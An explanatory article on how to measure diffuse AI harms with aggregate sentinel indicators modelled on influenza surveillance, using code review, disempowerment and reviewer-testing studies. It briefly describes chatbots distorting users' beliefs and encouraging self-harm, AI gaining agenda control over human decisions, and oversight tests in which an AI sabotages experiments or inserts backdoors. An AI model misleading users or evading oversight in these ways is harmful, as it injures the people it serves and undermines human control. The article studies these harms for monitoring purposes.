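# Sentinel indicators for AI harms that no single incident reveals

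## What sentinel indicators are and why incident reports miss some harms

A sentinel indicator is an aggregate measure, collected repeatedly in the same way, meant to show a harm that individual reports would miss. The idea comes from public health, where agencies track influenza through weekly totals from clinics, laboratories and hospitals because they could not count every sick person. Researchers have started to apply the method to artificial intelligence (AI). Databases of AI incidents collect accidents, frauds and lawsuits, but they are much less suited to diffuse harm, which is spread over many people, with each case too small or too gradual for anyone to recognise and trace to AI. Possible examples include skills fading from disuse, firms no longer hiring beginners, and fewer people checking facts.

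### An example from code review

Programmers submit changes to a shared program as pull requests, which a colleague normally reads before they join the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined this process at a mid-sized software company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output of merged pull requests. Over the study period, the volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a comment from a human reviewer, which the researchers count as substantive review, fell from about 39% to about 21%.

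An individual reviewer would have noticed little difference. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The company kept merging about the same share of requests, and the share that undid earlier work fell slightly. Compared with other requests by the same author in the same month, AI-labelled requests were just as likely to get a human reviewer and drew about 9% more human comments. The thinning of review is visible only in the company's totals over time.

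It is unclear whether this has harmed anyone. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, but they caution that their measures cover a short period and miss many defects. Automated review rose from about 19% to about 84% of requests and may catch some of what people no longer look for. However, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) links growing volume to fatigue and to shallow or skipped review, which can leave unsolved problems in the code. If harm is building up this way, nobody has a reason to record it.

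### Why nobody files a report

A reviewer who wanted to report a harm with no single triggering event would not know what to enter as the incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, requires a harm or near-harm "event". AIAAIC, another public repository, requires the event to be "sudden". The EU AI Act limits "serious incident" to outcomes such as death, serious damage to health or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The OECD's definition is looser and includes a "circumstance or series of events", but it still requires an identifiable injury, rights violation, disruption or damage to follow. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) concludes that harms that accumulate without a precipitating event are unlikely to appear in the two databases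 it used. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, is similarly unlikely to capture dependency, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional disturbance.

Even a person who notices a harm may find its effect on them too small to justify challenging it. Smuha, a legal scholar, named this the "threshold problem". For example, an engineer who learns a little less from each review has too small a loss to make a complaint worthwhile. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) also distinguishes the sum of such small losses from harm to an interest that everyone shares, such as the rule of law. Harm to a shared interest may affect people who have never dealt with the AI system.

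Incident reports also miss harms that take a long time to appear. A system trained on copyrighted pictures may produce an infringing image today, which a database can record. It may also lower the value of human artists' work over many years, but *A Closer Look* deliberately left that kind of effect out of its coding of incidents because including it would have been speculation. Similarly, a software fault that a hurried reviewer let through may cause trouble only when someone alters the program much later, after the reviewer has forgotten the request or left the company.

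When a problem does appear, AI is rarely the only possible cause. The author, the reviewer, the deadline and the productivity target could also have contributed to the faulty change. Smuha uses the term "knowledge gap problem" for cases in which opaque systems keep people from noticing a harm and then from proving what caused it. Heidi Lund, an adviser at Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), sees the same obstacle in EU law. In the Board's *Collective Societal Risks*, she argues that the rules presuppose individual harm, identifiable incidents and clear causality, whereas the effects that concern her develop gradually across a population and are hard to attribute to one actor or one breach.

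Better reporting forms would help only a little. Sidhu and colleagues note that the companies that build and deploy AI may be unable to detect incidents with diffused effects. That leaves detection to the people affected, but they see no event, feel little and cannot name the cause. Existing records show the effects of this problem. News-based databases over-represent dramatic events, according to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that the accumulated data reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur. For harms too diffuse or too private to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the platforms themselves.

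### Four kinds of disease surveillance

Epidemiologists face a similar difficulty with any common illness that most patients recover from at home. *Innovations in public health surveillance* (Rilkoff, Struck and colleagues, 2024) defines public health surveillance as the continuous, systematic collection and interpretation of health data to guide action. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses several forms of surveillance at once to track influenza, and its *U.S. Influenza Surveillance* describes the whole system.

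*Case reporting* means that doctors and laboratories notify the authorities of every case. For influenza, CDC reserves it for rare, serious events. Children's deaths from laboratory-confirmed influenza have been notifiable since 2004, and human infections with a novel influenza A virus since 2007. Each case is recognisable and important enough to report individually. AI incident databases follow this model, usually without the legal duty to report.

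*Sentinel surveillance* collects data from a chosen set of sites rather than trying to capture every case. The sites report at regular intervals, in a common format, whether or not anything unusual has happened. Reports from uneventful weeks are as important as reports from bad ones because they are needed to establish what a normal week looks like.

*Syndromic surveillance* tracks symptoms or other early signs instead of waiting for a confirmed diagnosis, which makes it faster but less certain. About 83% of US emergency departments send data to a national syndromic system, often within 24 hours of a visit. A network can be both sentinel and syndromic, since "sentinel" refers to who reports and "syndromic" to what they report.

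*Excess mortality* is the number of deaths above the number expected from the season and past years. Because the method doesn't depend on doctors naming the disease on death certificates, it can show the death toll of an illness that went unrecognised in each patient. CDC uses a related but narrower method, comparing the weekly share of deaths due to pneumonia, influenza or COVID-19 with an expected seasonal level.

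The last three are the useful models for diffuse AI harm because they can work even when nobody involved in a single case recognizes it as a case of harm.

### The influenza network

The US Outpatient Influenza-like Illness Surveillance Network, or ILINet, is a clear example of a sentinel indicator. Each week, about 4,000 outpatient providers tell CDC how many patients they saw in total and how many had influenza-like illness, which CDC defines as a temperature of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough, a sore throat or both. The definition doesn't require a laboratory test, so the count also includes patients with other respiratory infections if their symptoms fit.

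CDC divides the number of visits for influenza-like illness by the total number of visits. CDC's *U.S. Outpatient Influenza-like Illness Surveillance Network (ILINet)* (2020) records that in the week that began on 29 September 2019, 2,911 sites reported 21,918 such visits out of 1,458,078, or 1.5%. For the national figure, CDC weights each state's percentage by its population so that a state with many reporting clinics does not dominate.

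The raw count would be misleading because the number of reporting sites keeps changing. In 2008, when the network still had "Sentinel Providers" in its name, CDC received reports from about 1,300 sites a week. Ten years later, it received them from about 2,200, according to CDC's *Overview of Influenza Surveillance in the United States*. If 4,000 sites of the same average size had reported in that week of 2019, they would have logged about 30,100 visits for influenza-like illness, 37% more, with no more influenza in the country. The percentage would still have been 1.5%. The sites that report also vary from week to week, and CDC adjusts its state-level comparisons to account for this.

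To turn a count of harms into a rate, one must divide it by a denominator, which is the amount of use or the number of people. AI indicators need denominators because a count alone can hide a change. At the software company, each reviewer's count of substantive reviews stayed at about three a month, which would have raised no concern, but substantive reviews divided by pull requests fell from 39% to 21%. The choice of denominator also matters. The median pull request at that company grew from 35 to 61 lines, so comments per request and comments per line could move in different directions even if no reviewer changed habits.

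### Terms for judging an indicator

An indicator's *baseline* is the level and normal variation expected without the harm, and its *alarm threshold* is the value at which analysts declare it abnormal. How good the alarms are depends on a few other quantities, which are easier to follow with an invented example.

Suppose that 200 companies track their review rates, and that in 20 of them review has become too thin to catch serious faults. The indicator raises an alarm at 16 of those 20, so its *sensitivity*, the share of true problems that it detects, is 80%. It gives no alarm at 171 of the 180 sound companies, so its *specificity*, the share of sound companies at which it stays silent, is 95%. Of the 25 alarms in total, 16 are true, so the *positive predictive value*, the share of alarms that are true, is 64%. This value falls when the problem is rarer. If only two of the 200 companies had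 the problem, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about ten false alarms and one or two true ones, and the positive predictive value would be around 14%.

*Timeliness* is the delay between a change in the world and its appearance in the data. The CDC ends its influenza reporting week on Saturday, asks for reports by Tuesday and publishes on Friday. By contrast, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mean reporting delay of 170 days for self-driving-car incidents in the AI Incident Database.

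A *leading indicator* changes before a harm occurs, and a *lagging indicator* changes afterwards. Defects that users discover are a lagging indicator. A fall in human review is a leading indicator if less thorough review lets more defects through, and leading indicators in general have the weakness of relying on an assumed link to the harm. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose using review rates and similar measures as early signs that people no longer understand the code they approve, but concede that neither a change nor stability in these measures proves how well people understand it.

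### Where the disease analogy is weak

Mengesha and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that AI systems, like pathogens, reach populations of unknown size through contacts that are hard to measure. That is a fair argument about counting. Self-driving cars come close to the medical ideal, since California requires companies testing them to report collisions and also records the miles driven, which provide a denominator. But collisions can be counted this way because each happens at a particular time and place, which isn't true of some AI harms.

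The comparison starts to fail at diagnosis. In addition to the 4,000 outpatient providers, about 400 laboratories report how many specimens they tested and how many were positive, so when coughs and fevers rise, CDC can find out whether influenza is responsible. Most diffuse AI harms have no such test and therefore no confirmed cases. Bodkin and colleagues propose a partial substitute in which independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, without AI help, and grade their understanding. Analysts could then compare review rates with audit grades, much as CDC compares symptom counts with laboratory results. Without a test, AI indicators resemble wastewater monitoring, which detects infections in people who never see a doctor but, as Rilkoff and colleagues note, often leaves analysts unable to tell why a signal rose or fell.

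Influenza also subsides for part of each year, so CDC can calculate its national baseline, 3.1% of visits for the 2025–26 season, from weeks in which little of the virus circulates. AI use has no recurring low period from which to measure a new baseline. In their study of open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues instead used the first quarter of 2024 as a reference, because their methods detected no AI-written pull requests in it. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had dropped to 36% of the 2024 rate on requests with signs of AI use and to 46% on requests without them. The comparison cannot show why comments fell almost as far on the second group. Much of its code may have come from AI that left no trace, reviewers with longer queues may skim everything, or something unrelated to AI may have changed.

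Even influenza indicators can become unreliable. The CDC long followed the share of deaths involving pneumonia or influenza, until COVID-19 caused so many pneumonia deaths that the measure no longer tracked influenza in the same way. AI tools change faster, and workplaces change around them. Late in the study by He and colleagues, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. If a firm stops asking people to read code, the share of changes with a human comment falls to zero and no longer measures how carefully people read.

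## Defining the harm before choosing a measure

Whether the loss of human code review is a harm depends on what the company wanted from the review. If it wanted fewer faults, an automated reviewer may do just as well, and the right measure is the number of faults that reach users. If it wanted someone on the staff to understand the program, the loss could be serious even while the fault count stays flat, and only a test of understanding would show it. More data on review rates can't settle which case applies. Analysts therefore need to write down the harm they suspect before they pick an indicator.

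Defining the harm first matters because an analyst who starts from data that is easy to get, such as survey answers on whether people use AI, can nearly always think of a harm to match. For a gradual loss of human control over military systems, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recommends starting with a formal framework that clearly defines the problem, and suggests that studies over time might then detect the loss before its worst effects.

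### What a definition should contain

A definition that can guide measurement has five parts:

- *Who is affected.* This should be a population that someone could count, such as newly qualified accountants in one country. It also supplies the denominator.
- *What they lose.* The loss might be a skill, an income or a say in a decision. If analysts can describe it only as "relying on AI too much", they have defined heavy use and not yet a harm.
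- *How AI use leads to the loss.* The path should be written out step by step, since each step is something to measure before the harm arrives.
- *How long it takes.* This determines how often to measure, and how long an indicator must stay flat before anyone should find it reassuring.
- *What would show that it is not happening.* Without an answer fixed in advance, believers can read a bad result as proof and a good result as a sign that it is too early to tell.

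The path to the harm often matters most, because it can determine whether a rising number signals improvement or damage. MIT describes an economic model in which accurate AI advice gives each person less reason to learn. People's efforts to learn also maintain the general knowledge that everyone draws on, so that knowledge erodes. In the model, modestly accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off. Tracking the quality of AI answers would show steady improvement as the harm grew. A measure based on the model's path would instead track how much effort people still put into learning.

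When a harm develops through many steps, each step needs evidence. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks when individual workers' dependence on AI accumulates to the point where an institution's staff are still formally accountable but have less real control. Showing that individual workers depend on AI would not establish that the institution has reached this point.

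### A hard case: human influence over society

Very broad harms are difficult to fit into this form. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover by AI. In their account, these systems serve people partly because people exert some control deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems have needed people in order to function. A government that relies on taxes from wages, for example, has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated whatever its leaders think of them.

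As AI replaces human work and thinking, both kinds of influence could weaken. AI may also be more effective at pursuing any goals these systems already have that don't match what people want. Changes in one domain then drive changes in the others, because economic power shapes politics and culture, and cultural change alters how people vote and spend. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

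They propose measures for each domain:

| Domain | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of national income; the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI; the amount AI systems spend without human supervision; the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries |
| Culture | The share of widely consumed content made mainly by AI; how common and how deep people's relationships with AI systems are; changes in how culture passes between people |
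| State | The complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it; the role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and security; how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes |

Few of these measure a loss directly. The share of content made by AI would rise in the same way whether it served readers better or worse. The effectiveness of democratic mechanisms is much closer to the harm but much harder to quantify. Kulveit and colleagues recognize this gap, and their research priorities include distinguishing AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, and finding the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised.

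They also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people stay well off or grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks. In the absolute form, they struggle to meet even basic needs. An indicator can detect one and miss the other. Suppose people receive 80 of an economy's 100 units of income, and after a long boom they receive 120 of 600. A measure of living standards would show no problem because their income has risen by half, but their share has dropped from 80% to 20%.

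People could disagree about whether the drop in that example is a harm. Hereditary aristocrats lost relative power as countries industrialised, and many were no worse off for it. A falling share matters more where people must compete for something scarce, such as land, or where they need influence to correct an institution that has stopped serving them. A definition should specify which of these losses it covers.

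*Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard inspired by the idea of gradual disempowerment, aims to monitor "key indicators of AI's growing influence across economic, cultural, and social systems". It describes a process in which AI takes over human roles in labour, creativity, governance, companionship and decision-making while human participation and influence decline. Its stated aim covers AI's growing influence but not the human decline. A count of firms that use AI, or of people who have an AI companion, is an adoption measure and does not by itself show harm. To track the decline, a dashboard would also need measures of what people can still do or decide. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, makes the same criticism of many proposed metrics.

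### Is influence too contested to measure?

Some losses may be impossible to define in a way that everyone accepts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale of human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong and effective influence), but only as shorthand. It notes that any such assessment depends on judgments about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count, that a single value does not show how influence is distributed among people, and that dependence does not necessarily produce disempowerment.

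Suppose a city lets an AI system decide applications for social housing. Applicants get faster answers, clerks lose their discretion, and councillors may gain control because the system applies their rules exactly. Whether "human influence" over housing rose or fell depends on how much weight each group gets, and the weights cannot be determined from data.

The best reply is to define narrower losses. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, acknowledge that no widely accepted metrics exist and ask only who has the power to settle a collective decision. They borrow from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome by agreeing, and minimal if losing any one member would end that power. Their metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the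 minimal ones, and their composition.

In a committee of five that decides by majority, for example, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If all five members are people, all ten coalitions are entirely human. If AI systems take two of the seats, the minimal size is still three and people still hold a majority, but only one of the ten coalitions is entirely human, so the change in composition is visible before people lose their majority. With a third AI seat, no human coalition can decide anything alone, while the three AI systems can.

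Moon and Boudreaux call this path AI enfranchisement. People can also drop out of the process, which they call disenfranchisement, or AI can control the agenda by shaping which options people see. Counting the seats on the committee would not detect agenda control. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by RAND, the US research organisation where both men work, Boudreaux describes it as the subtlest of the three because people never learn what the AI left out.

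Narrowing the question limits the conclusions that can be drawn. The coalition measures can show that people have lost votes on housing committees, but not whether the city's residents are worse off, and a collection of such findings would not prove the sweeping claim that Kulveit and colleagues make. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with the AI model Claude, likewise separates the "situational" disempowerment it examines from the more permanent and structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The narrower question is still worth using for monitoring, because people who disagree about what empowerment means can agree on who holds a vote.

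### AI exposure without AI use

Even a narrow definition of the harm has to identify who is in contact with AI, and that takes more than counting users. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) propose that population health studies routinely measure AI exposure, meaning how much contact people have with AI, as they already measure diet and physical activity. The studies would record each person's access to AI, which tools they use, how intensively, for what purpose and how dependent they are on them. They would also record features of the surrounding institutions, such as regulation and how platforms handle data.

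Air pollution researchers distinguish the concentration of a pollutant in a city's air from the amount that one resident breathes in. Parikh and colleagues make the same distinction for AI. *Personal exposure* is a person's voluntary use of AI, such as asking a chatbot for medical advice. *Ambient exposure* comes through the shared environment, whether or not the person chooses to use AI. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may still have an insurance claim assessed by AI, read a news feed arranged by an algorithm, or wait in an emergency department queue that depends on automated triage. The two kinds can overlap, as when a person chooses to read health advice that an algorithm selected.

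Ambient exposure probably leaves few unexposed people to serve as a comparison group. A single model update can change exposure for millions of people wherever they live, and one person's use can alter what an algorithm shows to that person's friends. Suppose a harm would affect 10% of people in a world without AI, ambient exposure raises this to 13% for everyone, and personal use adds another two percentage points. A study comparing users with non-users would find rates of 15% and 13% and report an effect of two points, when the full effect on users was five.

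Users and non-users also differ in education. In a US survey of 1,163 adults that Parikh and colleagues analysed, 73% of people without a high school diploma said they rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. More educated people also tend to be healthier, so a simple comparison could attribute to AI a difference in health that is due to education. Data from AI companies can't solve this problem because they cover only active users. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on them to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. They suggest instead studying what happens when a platform changes its safety filters or a government passes a law, since such changes shift exposure for reasons unrelated to any one person's health.

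Parikh and colleagues give an example of a study design that contains most of the parts of a good definition. The population is adolescents aged 13 to 17 with no earlier diagnosis of depression. The exposure is chatbot use over 12 months, measured through self-reports and app logs. The outcome is a new depressive episode, identified by a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on a standard questionnaire. The researchers also anticipate a rival explanation, that adolescents who are already prone to depression seek out chatbots. The design leaves open whether exposure is harmful, because they expect that moderate use could help people while extreme use harms them. They found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes.

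### From a definition to candidate measures

A common worry about AI is that professionals will no longer be able to do a critical task when the AI fails. As stated, this is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which professionals, which task, or how badly they would have to perform to count as unable.

A health authority could narrow the worry to triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. Parikh and colleagues cite studies in which AI improved triage, so any harm would accompany a real benefit. The harm would affect triage nurses in departments that use an AI tool, and their patients. These departments would lose the ability to sort patients without the tool as accurately as their nurses did before it arrived. The suspected path is that nurses accept most of the tool's suggestions and get less practice, new nurses never learn to manage without it, and the department lets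 its manual procedures lapse. When the tool fails, nurses would then send some very sick patients to wait.

Staff turnover gives a rough idea of how long this might take. If 15% of nurses leave each year, regardless of how long they have worked there, and every replacement has trained only with the tool, then after five years about 56% of the staff will never have done the job without it. A good result after one year would therefore be weak evidence about new nurses. The authority might agree to drop the claim if, after five years, nurses working without the tool still sorted a standard set of cases as accurately as their predecessors had, within a margin set at the start. It would then have to test nurses before the tool arrives. If it doesn't, it could use nurses in departments that never adopted the tool as the comparison, but some of them may have trained with it elsewhere.

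The number of departments that use the tool shows only the size of the population at risk. Measuring steps along the path to harm could provide an early warning. The authority could count how many shifts a year each nurse works without the tool, or track two of the trends that RAND suggests, how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. A fall in overrides would be ambiguous, however, because nurses would also override the tool less often if it improved. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. A triage department would need enough nurses who can work without the tool to cover a full shift, and up-to-date manual procedures.

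Outages of the tool would provide the most realistic test. The authority could compare how long urgent patients waited during an outage with how long they waited at the same hour in other weeks. But outages may be rare, and one that also takes down patient records would cause delays even if the nurses were highly skilled.

Regular drills with the tool off come closest to measuring the loss in the definition. They test unassisted performance, which is how well people do a task without AI. The authority would have to choose the nurses at random, since volunteers may be the most confident. It should track the share of life-threatening cases that nurses rate as less urgent than they are, because the definition concerns very sick patients whom nurses send to wait. Overall accuracy could hide these errors. If five of 100 practice cases are life-threatening, a nurse who marks all five as minor and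 sorts the rest correctly is still 95% accurate.

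## Separating harm from the spread of AI

Many proposed measures of AI's effects would rise as AI spread, whether or not anyone was worse off. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises this problem with proposals to track gradual disempowerment, many of which do not distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. For example, if everyone used AI to write all their code, programmers would not necessarily be disempowered in any important sense, and many people would be glad that AI was doing so much valuable work. AI's share of new code would be the same whether or not programmers were disempowered.

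The post suggests adding other evidence to adoption measures, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job or industry. It also lists things researchers could measure more directly: how much formal power people have, how well they can predict what a system will do, whether they report being disempowered, and whether they approve AI decisions without checking them.

### Power, prediction and self-report

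Formal measures of power come from mathematical work on decision-making. Roughly, an agent has more power if it could achieve more of a wide range of possible goals from its current situation. Calculating this requires a model of what each available action leads to, which researchers can build for a small simulated world but not for a whole profession. The result also depends on whether the AI counts as part of a person's means. A programmer who can build ten kinds of application with AI but only three without it could be judged either more powerful than before or badly dependent. The post adds that people need to understand their options, since someone holding a remote control to the universe with unlabelled buttons would not be particularly empowered.

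Predictability measures how well people can foresee what an AI system will do. A painter can plan a particular image, whereas someone who prompts an image generator is closer to a curator, choosing among results they did not foresee. An employer could test predictability by asking loan officers to forecast an AI system's decisions on 100 applications. If they got 90 right last year and 60 this year, they would understand the system less well. The system might still serve them better, since one that has become more accurate than its users is also harder for them to predict.

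Self-report is cheaper but can miss harm that people don't notice. *Who's in Charge?* classified conversations with Claude by their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when users' messages, often expressing regret, suggested that they had acted on the AI's advice against their own values, but above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. A satisfaction survey would therefore have counted many of the misled users as content.

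### Planting errors to test reviewers

The post suggests sending reviewers examples that they should flag, to test whether they only rubber-stamp AI decisions. Unlike a count of AI use, this test can distinguish a department that checks the AI's work from one that doesn't.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind with 36 people who supervised an AI coding agent. Each participant had six Python programming tasks. In two of them the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the automatic checks, and in two it contained a defect that passed the checks. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a usable result, even though the instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement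 at four or five out of five.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. Sixteen participants caught one hidden defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher for the one they caught. An indicator based on self-report would probably work better if it followed the same people over time than if it compared averages across workplaces.

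Detection rates also depend heavily on which errors are planted. In the coding experiment, they ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a company that planted harder errors each year would record a decline even if its reviewers stayed just as careful. Testing can also change how people review. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. Some of the gain may have come from practice, but reviewers who know about the test are no longer representative of the rest.

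Airports have more experience with this method. Many countries require them to project images of weapons or bombs onto some X-rays of passengers' bags, partly to identify screeners who miss too many. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that the images sometimes look unrealistic, which might let screeners score well by recognising fakes. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that 102 students searching for a rare letter T among Ls missed fewer of the real targets when the researchers added extra ones with feedback. In a follow-up with two kinds of target, the benefit was greater for the kind planted more often. A company that plants only arithmetic errors may therefore improve its staff's checking of arithmetic while learning little about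 whether they would question a false assumption.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes testing an organisation's whole oversight system. An AI system would follow instructions to sabotage experiments or insert backdoors in a controlled copy of the organisation's research environment, and the organisation would report the percentage of attempts it detected. The paper acknowledges that such experiments do not quite measure oversight in real work.

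A reply to *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that planted errors would probably catch many oversight failures, but mainly the expected ones that are easy to turn into a test, and would miss failures caused by an institution's incentives. For example, managers may refuse to act on a correctly identified problem because they fear liability, or may act too slowly. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which reviewers cannot in practice exercise independent judgment, and calls for explicit tests of reviewing power. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise treats error detection as only one of three ways oversight can reduce harm, alongside handover and synergy between people and AI, which is the most demanding.

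An organisation could partly answer this objection by recording whether anyone with the authority to stop the process heard about each planted error, whether they acted and how long they took. The managers would have to be unaware of the test, which is hard to arrange in a small organisation.

### Three quantities in one count

Incident reports have their own version of the adoption problem, because the number of reports is the product of three quantities:

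*reports = amount of use × harm per use × probability of reporting*

In this invented example, all three change within a year:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 | × 4 |
| Harm per use | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | × ½ |
| Total harms | 100 | 200 | × 2 |
| Probability of reporting | 10% | 20% | × 2 |
| Reports | 10 | 40 | × 4 |

If use of an AI system quadruples and the rate of harm per use halves, total harm doubles. If reports of harm also quadruple, someone who saw only the reports might conclude that the system had become four times as dangerous, even though the rate of harm had fallen.

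The total matters for deciding how much help victims need and whether a harm warrants public money or limits on deployment. Comparing two products or judging whether a safeguard worked requires the rate. A low rate can still produce a large total. *Who's in Charge?* found severe potential to distort a user's beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, and calculated that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have about 76,000 such conversations a day.

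Neither figure shows whether people would be better off without the system. If the four million uses in the second year had replaced human advice that harmed one person in 5,000, that advice would have caused 800 harms, compared with 200 from the system. Mengesha and colleagues recommend subtracting the harm that AI prevents by displacing other causes of harm.

An overall rate can also change when people start using AI for different things. The Claude study found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations of each kind, with rates of 8% and 0.5%. The overall rate is 4.25%. If conversations about software triple, it drops to about 2.4%, although neither kind has become safer. The study's overall rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025, so the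 study also checked the trend within high-risk subjects, and the rate rose there too. However, the trend came from conversations that users chose to rate, and the people giving feedback may have changed.

The formula fits diffuse harm badly. The probability that such harm is reported is close to zero, so reports stay near zero whatever happens to the other two quantities. "Harm per use" also means little when the damage accumulates, since no single consultation makes a nurse forget how to sort patients. For such harms, analysts would do better to measure the loss directly in a defined group of people and use the group's size as the denominator.

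### Six phases, tested on self-driving cars

Two research groups tried in 2026 to separate harm from the spread of AI in real incident data. Abraham and colleagues sort each type of incident into one of six phases: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, or rare and mitigated. "Endemic" means the harm persists at a stable level. Their statistical method adjusts the counts for reporting delays, growth in use and media attention, then assigns a phase based on how high the adjusted count is and whether it is rising.

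Self-driving cars allowed them to test the method against California's mandatory collision reports. The researchers applied the same phase rules separately to the AI Incident Database and to California's records, month by month from January 2019 to February 2025. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement:

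*(0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062*

The database recorded at most four incidents a month, and none in 54% of months, while California recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The counts differ partly because the database also includes incidents outside California and depends on what journalists find newsworthy. But the data on most other AI harms is of this kind, usually with no official record to check it against.

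From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents in the database was roughly flat, and incidents per million miles driven appeared to fall. The fall could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.27), so it is weak evidence that the cars became safer.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should interpret the data, using statistics as an aid. By reading the individual reports, they identified Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, the acceleration of deployment after Cruise entered the market, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so they interpreted the changes they found as changes in how many cars were on the road. They acknowledge that this method could not show whether each car had become more dangerous.

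They also applied the method to deepfakes, which have no official record and no obvious denominator. They estimated exposure from the number of people who had bookmarked eight deepfake projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The adjusted figures shifted upward in March 2022, about a year before raw counts surged, and stayed high for 43 months. Bookmarks may be a poor measure of how many deepfakes people make. The six-phase rules classified those 43 months as "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers used their own judgment and preferred "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any intervention reduced the risk at a structural level.

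### Separate trends for harm and exposure

Mengesha and colleagues compare only two periods and estimate the trend in harm separately from the trend in exposure, by which they mean opportunities for the harm to occur. The two trends together place a harm in one of four categories:

| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
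| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

Trends are often easier to estimate than levels because a constant bias cancels out. If people had reported 10% of harms in both years of the invented example, reports would have doubled from 10 to 20, just as total harm did. When the evidence is too weak even for a trend, the framework leaves the harm unclassified, as it did for cyberattacks and deepfake scams.

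The main example is how often chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage thoughts of suicide or self-harm when Americans raised them. Incident reports alone showed an absurd jump, from two harms in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, because two of the 2025 entries in the AI Incident Database covered large numbers of users or chatbots instead of individual cases.

The researchers combined usage statistics with figures published by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They estimated that relevant conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while harmful responses rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The rate of harmful responses fell from about 60% to 33%, which put the harm in the "mitigating" category even though the number of harmful responses had grown by two-thirds. After roughly allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, they gave "mitigating" a probability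 of 59% and "escalating" 10%, with the rest unclassifiable.

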